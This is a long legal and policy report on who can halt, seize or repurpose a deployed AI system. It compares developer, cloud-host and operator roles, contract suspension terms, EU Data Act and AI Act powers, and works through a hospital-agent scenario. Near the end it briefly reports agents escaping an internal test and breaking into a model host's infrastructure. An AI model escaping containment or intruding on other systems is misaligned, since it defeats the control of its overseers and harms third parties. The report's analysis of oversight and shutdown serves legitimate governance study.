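# Who Controls a Deployed AI System: Custody, Seizure and Shutdown Rights When Developer, Host, Operator and State Disagree

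## The parties and what each can switch off

Control over a deployed AI system is the power to stop it, take it over or change its use. One company seldom holds all of that power. One firm trains the model, another may own the computers it runs on, a third operates it, and each answers to at least one government. When these parties disagree about whether to keep the system running, the outcome depends on who has the legal right to decide and who can carry out the decision.

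In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes "technical affordances" from "interruption authority". Technical affordances are the interruptions that are materially possible, including who can carry them out, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority concerns who may stop what, on what conditions and over whose objection. He argues that talk of a "kill switch" makes the allocation of power look like an engineering task.

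### The parties and the acts in dispute

The *developer* is the company that trained the model and usually holds the rights in its *weights*, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, a process called *inference*. The *cloud host* owns or runs the servers on which inference takes place. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the system and directs its use, such as a bank or a ministry. In this report, an *owner* is a party with legal title to a given part of the system (weights, hardware or data), so one system can have several owners. *Custody* is physical or technical possession of the weights or machines, regardless of who owns them.

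A single company can fill several of these roles. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how AI could be regulated through cloud companies, notes that some leading developers manage their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company.

A state can be involved because the servers are on its territory or because a company is based there. The *hosting jurisdiction* is the state where the servers are located. A company's *home jurisdiction* is the state where it is based, whose law binds it wherever its servers are. For an American cloud company with a data centre in Finland, the home jurisdiction is the United States and the hosting jurisdiction is Finland.

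To *halt* a system is to stop it running. To *seize* it is to take custody of it from another party. To *repurpose* it is to use it for something its developer or operator did not agree to. Halting is by far the easiest because it requires control of only one essential part. An official who cuts the electricity to a server hall, for example, halts everything inside but cannot then use any of it. Seizing a system requires taking the weights or the machines, and because weights are files, a party that loses one copy may still have another. Repurposing requires a working system with its computing power and connections intact.

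### The parts of a running system

A language model only produces output. If a user asks it to send an email, the model outputs a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends it. Perez concludes that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the action whatever the model produces. He therefore treats the "system" as the whole assembly. The table shows the usual position for each part, though individual contracts vary.

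| Part | Usual owner | Usual custody | What happens if someone withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Whoever runs inference: developer, cloud host or operator | That copy stops; other copies keep running |
| Inference servers | Cloud host, or a developer with its own data centres | The same company, in the hosting jurisdiction | Every model on them stops until it moves elsewhere |
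| Access credentials (the keys and passwords that open an account or service) | The company that issues them | Operator, though the issuer can revoke them | One customer loses access; the rest keep it |
| Connected tools (email, records, payments) | Operator or its software suppliers | Operator or its software suppliers | The model still answers but cannot act through that tool |
| Chips | Owner of the servers | Whoever houses the servers | The servers stay up, but a large model no longer runs at a useful speed |
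| Power | Utility or data-centre company | Utility or data-centre company | The whole building stops, unrelated customers included |

A party with credentials can stop a system much more precisely than one that cuts its power. The party cutting the power may also know little about what it is stopping. According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud host has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. That is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or just running one, but finer details would require access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also write that a host could enforce rules by restricting a customer's computing power, refusing to deploy a model that breaks the rules, or disabling a system that is already misbehaving.

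### Five deployments

In the simplest arrangement, the developer serves the model through its own website or programming interface. The operator sends requests over the internet and never receives the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer can then update safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down entirely. The developer can therefore cut off every customer at once, while the operator can stop only its own use. If the developer runs the model on rented servers, the cloud host can also shut it down.

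A developer has less control when a cloud company offers its model on the cloud company's own platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one per developer in each region. Developers have no access to those accounts, to the logs or to what customers type. AWS therefore controls the running copy, and a developer that wants to stop it has to go through AWS.

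Who can stop a model also depends on which product the customer buys from the cloud provider. AWS customers can buy the models of Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, through a separate product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates that product's inference stack, while AWS handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic can therefore stop the model, and AWS can presumably cut off customers' access to it through AWS. The hosting jurisdiction is less certain, because requests may go to Anthropic's primary cloud unless the customer restricts them to a geography. Anthropic also notes that customers can run work on more than one platform and switch when one fails, so halting the model on one platform may only move the work to another.

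Some customers, mostly governments and firms with strict secrecy rules, want the model on their own premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions that Google sells them, a fully disconnected ("air-gapped") one on hardware that Google supplies and a connected one on the customer's own hardware. If the operator's own staff run the disconnected network, the operator controls whether the model runs. An outside developer cannot send it commands, and Anthropic told a US appeals court that this was true of its models at the Pentagon (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic*). The connected version needs a constant internet link, which Google uses to check that nobody has tampered with the software. If the link fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until it returns. A customer that owns its hardware therefore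 has less control over the model than one that runs the disconnected version on hardware from Google. Anyone who seized the customer's machine and unplugged it from the network would still have its eight chips, but the model would stop working after half an hour.

Once others have downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, the developer cannot shut it down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that after release, OpenAI can neither add safeguards against a determined attacker nor revoke access. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Each copy's operator can stop that copy, and so can the cloud host if the operator rents its servers. A developer can also lose this control if its weights are stolen. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI)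 and Foundation Models* (2025) states that developers whose weights leak will in effect be unable to shut down what others build with them.

A model inside a machine such as a vehicle may run entirely on an onboard computer. The person at the controls can stop it if the maker has fitted a brake or switch that overrides the software. The maker can stop it remotely only if it has built in a channel for such commands and the machine is connected. There may be no off switch at all. In the recorded incidents that Perez analysed, the capacity to stop the system was mostly missing for vehicles and robots. Stopping can also cause harm, since cutting a car's driving software at speed is more dangerous than letting the car pull over first.

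### Title, licence and possession

Title is legal ownership, a licence is the owner's permission to use something on stated terms, and possession is having the thing. When a van is leased, the owner keeps title while someone else has possession and permission to use it. The separation goes further with an AI model, because a copy can sit in a building its owner has never entered.

Under the terms for Google's air-gapped product, for example, Google keeps all intellectual property rights in its models, including versions that the customer has adapted with its own data. However, Google may not access or use those adapted versions, even after the contract ends. The customer receives a non-transferable licence for the length of the subscription and must guard the machines and track their custody. When the subscription ends, the customer must stop using the software and delete every copy.

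A third company can hold the machines. Cirrascale, a cloud firm, announced that it would run Google's Gemini models on its own premises for government and business clients, either connected or fully disconnected. Google owns the models, the client has a contractual right to use them, and Cirrascale holds the machines they run on. If Google ended a client's rights in a disconnected installation, continued use would be unlawful, but the model would keep working until someone at Cirrascale turned it off. Google's remedy would be to complain or sue.

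### How far a state can reach

A state has authority over people and property in its territory and over companies based there. Its police can seize machines from a server hall at home, but they cannot lawfully do so in another country without that country's consent. To affect servers abroad, a government has to work through somebody it can reach, usually by ordering a company at home to act on its foreign machines. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Perez recounts that the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. Such orders can be very effective, but only if the company obeys and still has technical control of the system.

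The hosting jurisdiction can seize the hardware, but it cannot easily compel a developer on another continent to supply passwords, updates or engineers. Heim and colleagues direct their proposals more at the legal entity that owns a data centre than at the place where it stands, which in effect favours the home jurisdiction. They concede that many countries must join the scheme, or the work will move to places with laxer rules.

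Other parties have almost no way to control a copy of a model that a state runs on its own servers. *Beyond Training* (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, including licensing, output filters and remote kill commands, against a state that hosts its own inference. It rated seventeen inadequate and none adequate. Most of them depend on a platform that such a state does not use.

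### An example: the hospital group

Suppose a hospital group outside the US runs an agent that reads referral letters, updates patient records and books operating theatres. A US developer trained the model, and a US cloud company runs it on servers in a third country, using a platform like Bedrock, where the cloud host operates the copy of the model. This choice of platform is realistic because Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need compliance with US health-privacy rules or want AWS alone to process their data. Google's disconnected product would be only a partial substitute, because Google forbids clinical use of its generative AI there, though it permits administrative uses such as scheduling.

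Any of these orders could arrive, and several could arrive in the same week:

- The US government orders the developer to end foreign access to the model.
- The US government orders the cloud host to close the hospital group's account.
- The developer decides that the group has broken its *usage policy*, the contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses, and tells the host to cut it off.
- A regulator in the hospital's country orders the group to suspend the agent after an error injures a patient.
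- A court in the hospital's country orders both US companies to keep the service running, because wards depend on it.
- A court in the hosting jurisdiction seizes the servers as evidence and forbids anyone to alter or delete what is on them.
- The government of the hosting jurisdiction declares an emergency and claims the computing capacity for its own hospitals.

The cloud host cannot obey both the order to close the account and the court order to keep the service running. The host can shut the agent down itself, and its home government can punish it directly, while the hospital's court can reach only the host's staff and assets in the hospital's country. The host would probably close the account and argue about damages later. An order to the developer is less certain to work, because the developer has no access to the running copy and needs the host's cooperation. If the hosting jurisdiction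 seizes the servers, the agent stops working for the hospital, but the new holder would not have a useful agent, because it would lack the connection to the patient records and perhaps the credentials to start the model.

The hospital group can halt the agent without anyone's help by revoking the agent's access to the records. To keep it running, the group needs the host's servers, a copy of the model and an active account. If the agent stops and the group has not arranged a second supplier, the staff go back to booking theatres by hand.

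## What developer and cloud contracts say about suspension

A developer or cloud host that wants to cut off a customer will usually look first at its contract with that customer. These contracts distinguish suspension, which blocks access while the agreement stays in force, from termination, which ends the agreement. Staff who rely on an AI agent lose access as soon as either takes effect. Suppliers typically owe the customer 30 days' notice to terminate without cause, but they can suspend almost at once.

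Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS publish standard terms for business customers. Large customers often negotiate their own terms and rarely publish them, so the standard terms mainly show what a customer gets without negotiating.

### Grounds and notice

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users has broken the usage policy, an applicable law or the ban on building competing models. A hospital with 4,000 staff could therefore lose access because of one employee. Anthropic may also suspend access if the service is at risk, if the law forbids it to supply the customer, or if doing so would become materially more expensive. Problems with Anthropic's own suppliers are also grounds for suspension. For example, if a cloud host stopped serving Anthropic, Anthropic could suspend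 customers who depended on that host.

The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) allows AWS to suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for a security risk, possible fraud, a material breach, an unpaid bill or insolvency. The broadest ground allows suspension if the customer's use could expose AWS or any third party to liability. Almost any agent that changes medical records or moves money could create such liability, so AWS has wide discretion, limited mainly by the requirement that its judgement be reasonable. The customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension.

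Under its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, if fees are overdue, or if suspension is necessary to deal with a "Security Emergency". Unlike Anthropic and AWS, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep a security suspension narrow. If a single user misbehaves, OpenAI can also ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer fails to act promptly.

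A newer version of OpenAI's agreement is dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that automatically tracks companies' terms, summarises its grounds for suspension as legal requirement, violation and the need to prevent harm. If that machine-written summary is right, the last ground is now wider, since many harms are not security emergencies.

| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
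| Notice of suspension | Takes effect at once on notice | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts, but may act without notice where needed |
| Termination without cause by the supplier | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No general right |
| Time to cure a material breach before termination | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Response to governments | Immediate termination to comply with law or government requests | Immediate termination if it reasonably believes the law forbids supply | Suspension if the law requires it |
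| Customer's data after termination | 30 days to retrieve it, with large exceptions | Anthropic destroys it on request | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions for serious fault |

The 30-day cure period in the table delays termination, but all three contracts let the supplier suspend the customer for the same breach on the first day. The customer may therefore have to fix the problem while its system is off.

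### Government orders

AWS may terminate immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". A request need not be legally binding, so an official could get an account closed by asking, if AWS was willing. Customers have stronger contractual protection against a government that wants to read their data, because AWS promises to hand over content only where necessary to comply with the law or a binding order.

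Anthropic may terminate if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, so the termination would comply with the contract even if that belief turned out to be mistaken. OpenAI's wording is the narrowest of the three because the law must actually require the suspension. None of the suspension and termination clauses obliges the supplier to challenge an order before obeying it. A customer that wants its supplier to go to court first would have to negotiate for that.

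### Data and custom models

AWS ordinarily keeps a departing customer's content for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying its bills. AWS makes no such promise if it terminated for cause, at a government's request, or because a technology partner withdrew, though it might still allow retrieval. Customers are least likely to have prepared for these cases.

Some customers also have a *fine-tuned* model, one adapted by further training on their own examples. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the examples remain the customer's content, but no clause gives the customer a copy of the resulting model. Anthropic's main contract grants no intellectual property beyond what it expressly states. A customer that loses access would presumably keep its examples but lose the adapted model, and would have to repeat the training with another supplier. AWS's service terms also forbid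 customers to move software supplied by AWS or its licensors outside the service without specific authorisation.

### What a customer can recover

Suppose an operator pays Anthropic $40,000 a month, and Anthropic suspends it for two weeks over a violation that never happened. The contract excludes all liability for the consequences of a suspension, so the operator would probably recover nothing. If the operator could show some other breach, its damages would be capped at the previous year's fees, $480,000 at most. It could not recover lost business or the cost of a substitute supplier. AWS also accepts no liability beyond any service credits when its services are unavailable, and it withholds those credits during a suspension.

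OpenAI's customers are in a somewhat better position. The liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits in OpenAI's agreement do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a customer that OpenAI knowingly cut off without grounds could argue that neither limit applies. This would be hard to prove, and the dispute would go to an arbitrator after an attempt at informal settlement. By then, the customer would have needed another system anyway.

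An operator usually wants the service back, which means seeking an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Under Anthropic's terms, most disputes go to arbitration after 45 days of attempted settlement, but either side can still seek an injunction. For customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, Irish law governs, and any lawsuit outside arbitration must be brought in the Irish courts. For customers elsewhere, California law and courts apply.

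### Models bought through a cloud platform

An operator that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock has two contracts. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its own models there, and anyone who uses them accepts Anthropic's terms, including its right to suspend. The operator has also accepted AWS's customer agreement, which covers the account and the platform. Anthropic used the same arrangement for Google's platform, with a separate set of terms (Anthropic, 2024).

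Anthropic lets operators use its models on a cloud platform only if they comply with the platform's policies, so an operator that breaches AWS's rules also breaches Anthropic's. Either company may suspend the operator.

Anthropic's right to suspend a Bedrock customer is hard to exercise because AWS hosts and manages the service. Neither customer contract obliges AWS to cut someone off when Anthropic asks. Any such obligation would be in the agreement between the two companies, which is not public. A 2024 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described how AWS enforces developers' policies. If automated checks found a possible violation, AWS could ask the customer about its compliance with the developer's policy. AWS "may suspend" a customer that was unwilling or unable to comply, but the wording did not require it to.

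A developer can still press AWS to cut off a customer by withdrawing its models from Bedrock. AWS may terminate a customer's agreement immediately if AWS's relationship with a technology partner ends, or if the partner requires AWS to change how it provides the technology, so AWS could then cut off customers without breaching their contracts. Withdrawing the models would be a drastic way to stop one hospital, because it would affect every other Bedrock customer that used them.

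Anthropic normally cannot see a customer's work on Bedrock, but it now makes an exception for what it calls "Covered Models." For these, it may keep and review what customers type and what the model answers, even on a cloud platform and even if it had agreed to keep less. Anthropic is therefore more likely to find a violation on a system it does not run, though it would probably still need AWS to act on the violation.

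By contrast, AWS itself sells Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Bedrock, subject to the public licence that accompanies each model. Alibaba has no service contract with the operator, so it has no service of its own to suspend.

### Open-weight licences

The main Qwen3 models are released under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to use and copy the work. The main exception is that a user who sues over patents in the software loses the patent part of the licence. The licence has no usage policy and requires no account that the developer could close. AWS can still suspend an operator that runs Qwen on Bedrock, but the operator can download the same weights elsewhere and run them on its own machines or with another host.

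Other open-weight licences give the developer more control than the Apache licence does. Meta may terminate the licence for its Llama models if a user breaches the terms, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta cannot delete the user's copy itself, so in practice it would have to find the user and sue. An operator that needs a fallback is therefore legally safer with an Apache-licensed model, though it also needs the hardware and staff to run it.

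### Protections an operator can negotiate

The easiest improvement is a limit on suspension itself. An operator can ask for a written reason, a named contact, several days' notice except in an emergency, and a promise to block only the offending user or task. OpenAI's procedure for individual accounts already comes close to that last term. Suppliers give up little by accepting these terms, because they can still act at once against a real attack.

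Transition assistance clauses require the supplier to continue the service for an agreed period, perhaps three to six months, and help the customer move to a replacement. They are common in large outsourcing contracts. They work well when the supplier wants to leave for commercial reasons, but badly when a government has forbidden it to continue.

*Escrow* means a neutral third party keeps a copy of something and releases it if a stated event occurs. Software customers use it to get source code if their supplier fails. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the inference software and the configuration, and the customer would need a licence to use them and enough chips to run them. The deposit would also go out of date each time the developer released a new version. A developer whose weights are its most valuable asset has good reason to refuse. The termination clauses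 in the Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS standard terms do not provide for escrow.

Escrow could also fail in the very case where an operator outside the US might want it. If the US government forbade the export of a model to a German bank, an escrow agent in New York would have to obey the same order. An agent in Frankfurt that already held a copy of the weights would be harder to stop, but the developer would first need permission to send it there.

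A *step-in right* lets the customer take over running a service if the supplier fails to provide it. A ministry whose model runs on a dedicated rack in a contractor's building could negotiate the right to send in its own engineers. AWS could hardly give a Bedrock customer the same right, because the equipment serves many other customers.

Operators also need a right to stop. Anthropic's customers can terminate at any time by giving notice, and AWS's customers can close their accounts. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no general right to leave early, and a customer that has promised a minimum spend must still pay it. Any of these customers can stop sending requests, but that may not be enough if an agent is already working through a long task on the supplier's machines. An operator should therefore make sure it can end such a task itself or require the supplier to end it promptly. OpenAI's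 *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what their agents do and for supervising them, which is difficult without a way to stop them.

### European rules on switching and exit

The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, puts some of these protections into law. It gives customers of cloud and similar services a right to move to another provider or to their own premises. Under the text adopted in 2023, the contract may not require a customer to give more than two months' notice of a switch. The old provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime, and leave at least another 30 days for the customer to retrieve data. If the move is technically unfeasible in that time, the provider can take up to seven months. Charges for switching end in January 2027.

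The Act helps an operator that chooses to leave, but it neither forbids a supplier from suspending a customer nor entitles the customer to the model. The provider must hand over data including the customer's inputs and outputs, but not material protected by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. An operator could take its prompts, logs and answers to a new host, but it would still have no right to Claude's weights. It could take an open-weight model with it, because its right to use that model does not depend on the old host.

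Banks, insurers and other financial firms have stronger rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires them to document and test exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions, and to identify alternatives. Their contracts for these services must include an adequate transition period, in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere or brings the work in-house.

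AWS's standard right to terminate immediately on a government request does not fit easily with that requirement. A bank that used an AI agent for a critical function, such as checking payments for fraud, would need an addendum replacing the standard clause. Under DORA, the bank's supervisor can penalise it for signing an inadequate contract. But DORA gives the bank no way to run the model if the supplier stops anyway, so the tested alternative matters more than the transition clause.

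### When the US government is the customer

Governments have unusual bargaining power as customers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for US federal agencies, approved a modified version of OpenAI's agreement in April 2026. The modified version allows OpenAI to suspend an agency only if the law or a security emergency requires it, and only for as long as the problem reasonably lasts. Violating OpenAI's policies and paying late are no longer grounds for suspension.

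The agency must still follow the policies. If it does not, OpenAI has to bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, the statute that governs disputes over federal contracts. OpenAI must keep performing until the claim is finally resolved, and must comply with any decision of the contracting officer, the government official in charge of the contract. OpenAI could therefore have to serve an agency for months while arguing that the agency was misusing the model.

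The federal version also ranks the agreement's documents, with the order form first and OpenAI's policies last. A broader permission in an agency's order form would therefore override a conflicting usage policy. Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed a similar point in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI may still update its services, and an update could in principle make a model decline requests it previously answered. An agency that found the service materially worse could leave on 30 days' notice if it acted within five business days of hearing about the change. But if OpenAI used an update to punish a policy violation during a dispute, the agency would have a strong argument that OpenAI had broken its promise to keep performing.

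OpenAI made a separate agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, and its limits on surveillance rely on existing law. A news report on techyes.pages.dev objected that US intelligence agencies had judged several mass surveillance programmes after 2001 to be within the same legal limits. It quoted Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, who wrote that the deal "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance". If a contract forbids only what the law forbids, and the customer's own lawyers initially decide what the law allows, the developer will also find it hard to prove a breach that would justify suspending service.

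### The limits of a contract

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. An operator can get AWS to promise six months' notice, but that promise does not bind the US government, and a lawful order will normally excuse AWS from keeping it. The hosting jurisdiction can likewise seize servers regardless of what the companies using them have agreed. A contract cannot require a supplier to disobey the state, but a careful one can decide who bears the cost afterwards, for example by requiring the supplier to refund prepaid fees or pay for a move to another platform.

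Contracts are also weak against a party that already has the model, as with Google's disconnected installations. OpenAI's terms for software that customers install on their own systems let it end the licence by written notice, after which the customer must delete every copy. OpenAI would have to discover a breach before it could sue, and it might never be able to enforce a judgment against a foreign government.

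A supplier that runs the model, by contrast, can suspend service before a dispute is resolved, whether or not the contract allows it. The operator would then have to bring a claim, and under the standard caps on damages, a wrongful suspension might cost the supplier less than a single serious lawsuit from an injured patient. Concern for their reputation probably restrains suppliers more than damages do, since a host that cut off hospitals without good reason would lose other customers.

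### The hospital group's contracts

Suppose the hospital group is in Spain and its agent uses Claude through Bedrock. Its contract for the model is with Anthropic's Irish company, and its contract for the platform is with the AWS company that serves Spanish customers. It has accepted both companies' standard terms.

If the US government asks AWS to close the account, AWS may do so at once. AWS does not then promise the group any time to retrieve what it kept there, such as the agent's logs and instructions. If the group's patient records are in its own database, they are safe, but staff may struggle to work out which theatre bookings the agent had changed that morning. The group should therefore copy the logs to its own systems every day, which costs little and does not depend on anyone's cooperation.

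If Anthropic concludes that a doctor has broken the usage policy, it may suspend the whole group, although it would probably need AWS to carry out the suspension. The group's best response is to block the doctor's account and show both companies that it has. Anthropic has promised to make reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer fixes the problem. A negotiated clause requiring Anthropic to act against the individual user first would have avoided the interruption.

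A Spanish court might order the companies to keep the service running. Anthropic would argue that the contract requires such claims to be brought in Ireland. EU law allows courts in one member state to grant some urgent measures even when another state's courts have jurisdiction over the main dispute, so the group might still get a temporary order. An order against Anthropic's Irish company alone would be of limited use, because AWS runs the model. The group's lawyers would need to name the AWS company as well, and would face the clause that lets AWS terminate at a government's request.

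Moving to OpenAI would change the details more than the outcome. Under OpenAI's service terms, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Booking operating theatres is plainly administrative, but deciding from a referral letter which patient needs surgery first is closer to a medical judgement, so the group would want written confirmation that OpenAI permits this use before relying on the agent for it.

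The Data Act would let the group move to a different host with its data and a period of continued service if it decided to leave before any dispute began. After an immediate termination, it would have much less time. The group could reduce that risk by keeping an Apache-licensed model ready on its own servers, testing it on old referral letters, and giving it access to the booking system only if Claude became unavailable. The substitute might book theatres less efficiently, but neither Anthropic nor AWS would have a contractual right to suspend it.

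## Which enacted AI laws let a regulator halt a running system

A regulator doesn't need a contract to stop an AI system, but it does need a law that gives it the power, and few such laws exist. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. Several of those requirements apply only to companies and don't let officials order a halt.

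### How Perez chose and coded the instruments

Perez included instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. He left out vehicle codes, employment law and other rules for activities that existed before AI, as well as laws that ban a particular output, such as intimate deepfakes. As of July 2026, Australia, Canada, India and the UK had no binding AI statute to include.

For each instrument, he recorded whether an authority can order a halt, whether a private party has a duty to stop, and whether the system must have a built-in way to stop. He also recorded what the halt would affect: the running system, a service or its use, its availability on the market, or the development and release of a model. He excluded measures against a single user because the system keeps running for everyone else. He counted orders to end a violation if complying might require a company to stop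 providing the system.

Seven of the fifteen national or regional instruments contain a binding stop requirement. Counting all forty instruments makes such requirements look rarer than they are, because none of the other twenty-five contains one. Twelve of those are international texts, technical standards, and corporate or voluntary frameworks, and thirteen are US state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counted individually.

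The seven are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. In Perez's reading, only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The California law is very narrow. Since August 2026, a developer that learns that a licensee has disabled the labels on AI-made content must revoke that licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and state or local attorneys can sue to enforce this. Other licensees are unaffected.

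Perez finds much the same gaps in all seven instruments. None provides for stopping an agent's model, program and tools together or sets the order in which to stop them. Only China's 2026 rules require a company that stops a service because of a security threat to keep the records. No instrument specifies who may approve a restart, or on what evidence. An authority could therefore stop an agent lawfully and still lose the logs that would show what went wrong.

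### Stop buttons and company duties in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for AI systems and separate rules for the general-purpose models, such as Claude, that these systems can be built on. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act's term for the operator is "deployer".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, or built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider must design the system so that a human supervisor can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. The operator's staff use the button, and no public authority has the power to use it. The Act does not define a safe state. If an agent is halfway through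 rearranging a day's operations, a safe halt could mean finishing the changes or reversing them.

Two other articles require companies to stop a system themselves. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26, an operator must suspend use if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Each company decides for itself whether it has such a reason. Perez objects that the operator depends on the provider's instructions and has no independent way to find the risks.

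The duty to build the stop button can also fall on a company that does not control the model. If the Spanish hospital group built its own agent on Claude and that agent counted as high-risk, the group would probably be the provider as well as the operator. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system also becomes its provider, and the original provider must then help the new one. Under the 2026 amending regulation, this help includes technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The regulation does not mention help with stopping the system.

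The amending regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital's agent installed in 2026 could therefore run for years without the law requiring a stop button, although replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

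### National authorities and the EU's AI Office

Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, have had powers over risky AI systems since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act requires the company to take corrective action within at most 15 working days, which may include withdrawing or recalling the system. If the company does not do enough, the authority can itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

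Only a recall is certain to apply to a system that a customer is already using. Under the amended definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawal only keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. After a withdrawal, other hospitals could not buy the agent, but existing customers could presumably keep using it.

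Until December 2027, authorities have few violations to act on, mainly breaches of the Act's bans on certain practices and of its transparency rules. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act, but most of the article that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed. If the hospital group's agent injured a patient tomorrow, a Spanish regulator would probably find health or medical-device law more useful than the AI Act.

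The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, solely responsible for certain systems. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and some that financial institutions provide. The Spanish authority would remain responsible for an agent that the hospital group built on Claude.

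The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. It can also order a company to retain any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance, which partly fills the gap Perez found in preserving evidence. Its inspectors can seal premises and records in the EU for as long as an inspection requires. Sealing could keep evidence intact, but it does not authorise the Office to take the servers or run the model.

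These procedures are slow for an emergency. Before it finds a company in violation, the AI Office must send preliminary findings and then allow a reasonable period for compliance. A company that ignores a corrective order can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a violation in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to answer.

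### The Commission's power to recall a model

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, but does not have to. Perez treats the request as binding because a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

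The provider has to carry out the recall, because the article gives the Commission no control over the model. The Act defines the recall of an AI system but not of a model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic, for example, would have to get Claude removed from Amazon Bedrock or only stop offering it directly. A recall of an open-weight model could take down the developer's download page, but it could not remove copies people have already downloaded.

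The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies a similar problem with the term "serious incident", which lawmakers defined for AI systems and did not adapt when they added the rules for models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the institute's view, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly make this a serious incident under the Act.

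That break-in also prompted the Commission's clearest warning so far. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). However, the Act exempts testing done before a model or system goes on the market, so a recall might not have applied if the agents had been using an unreleased model.

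The Commission has mostly used its new powers to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

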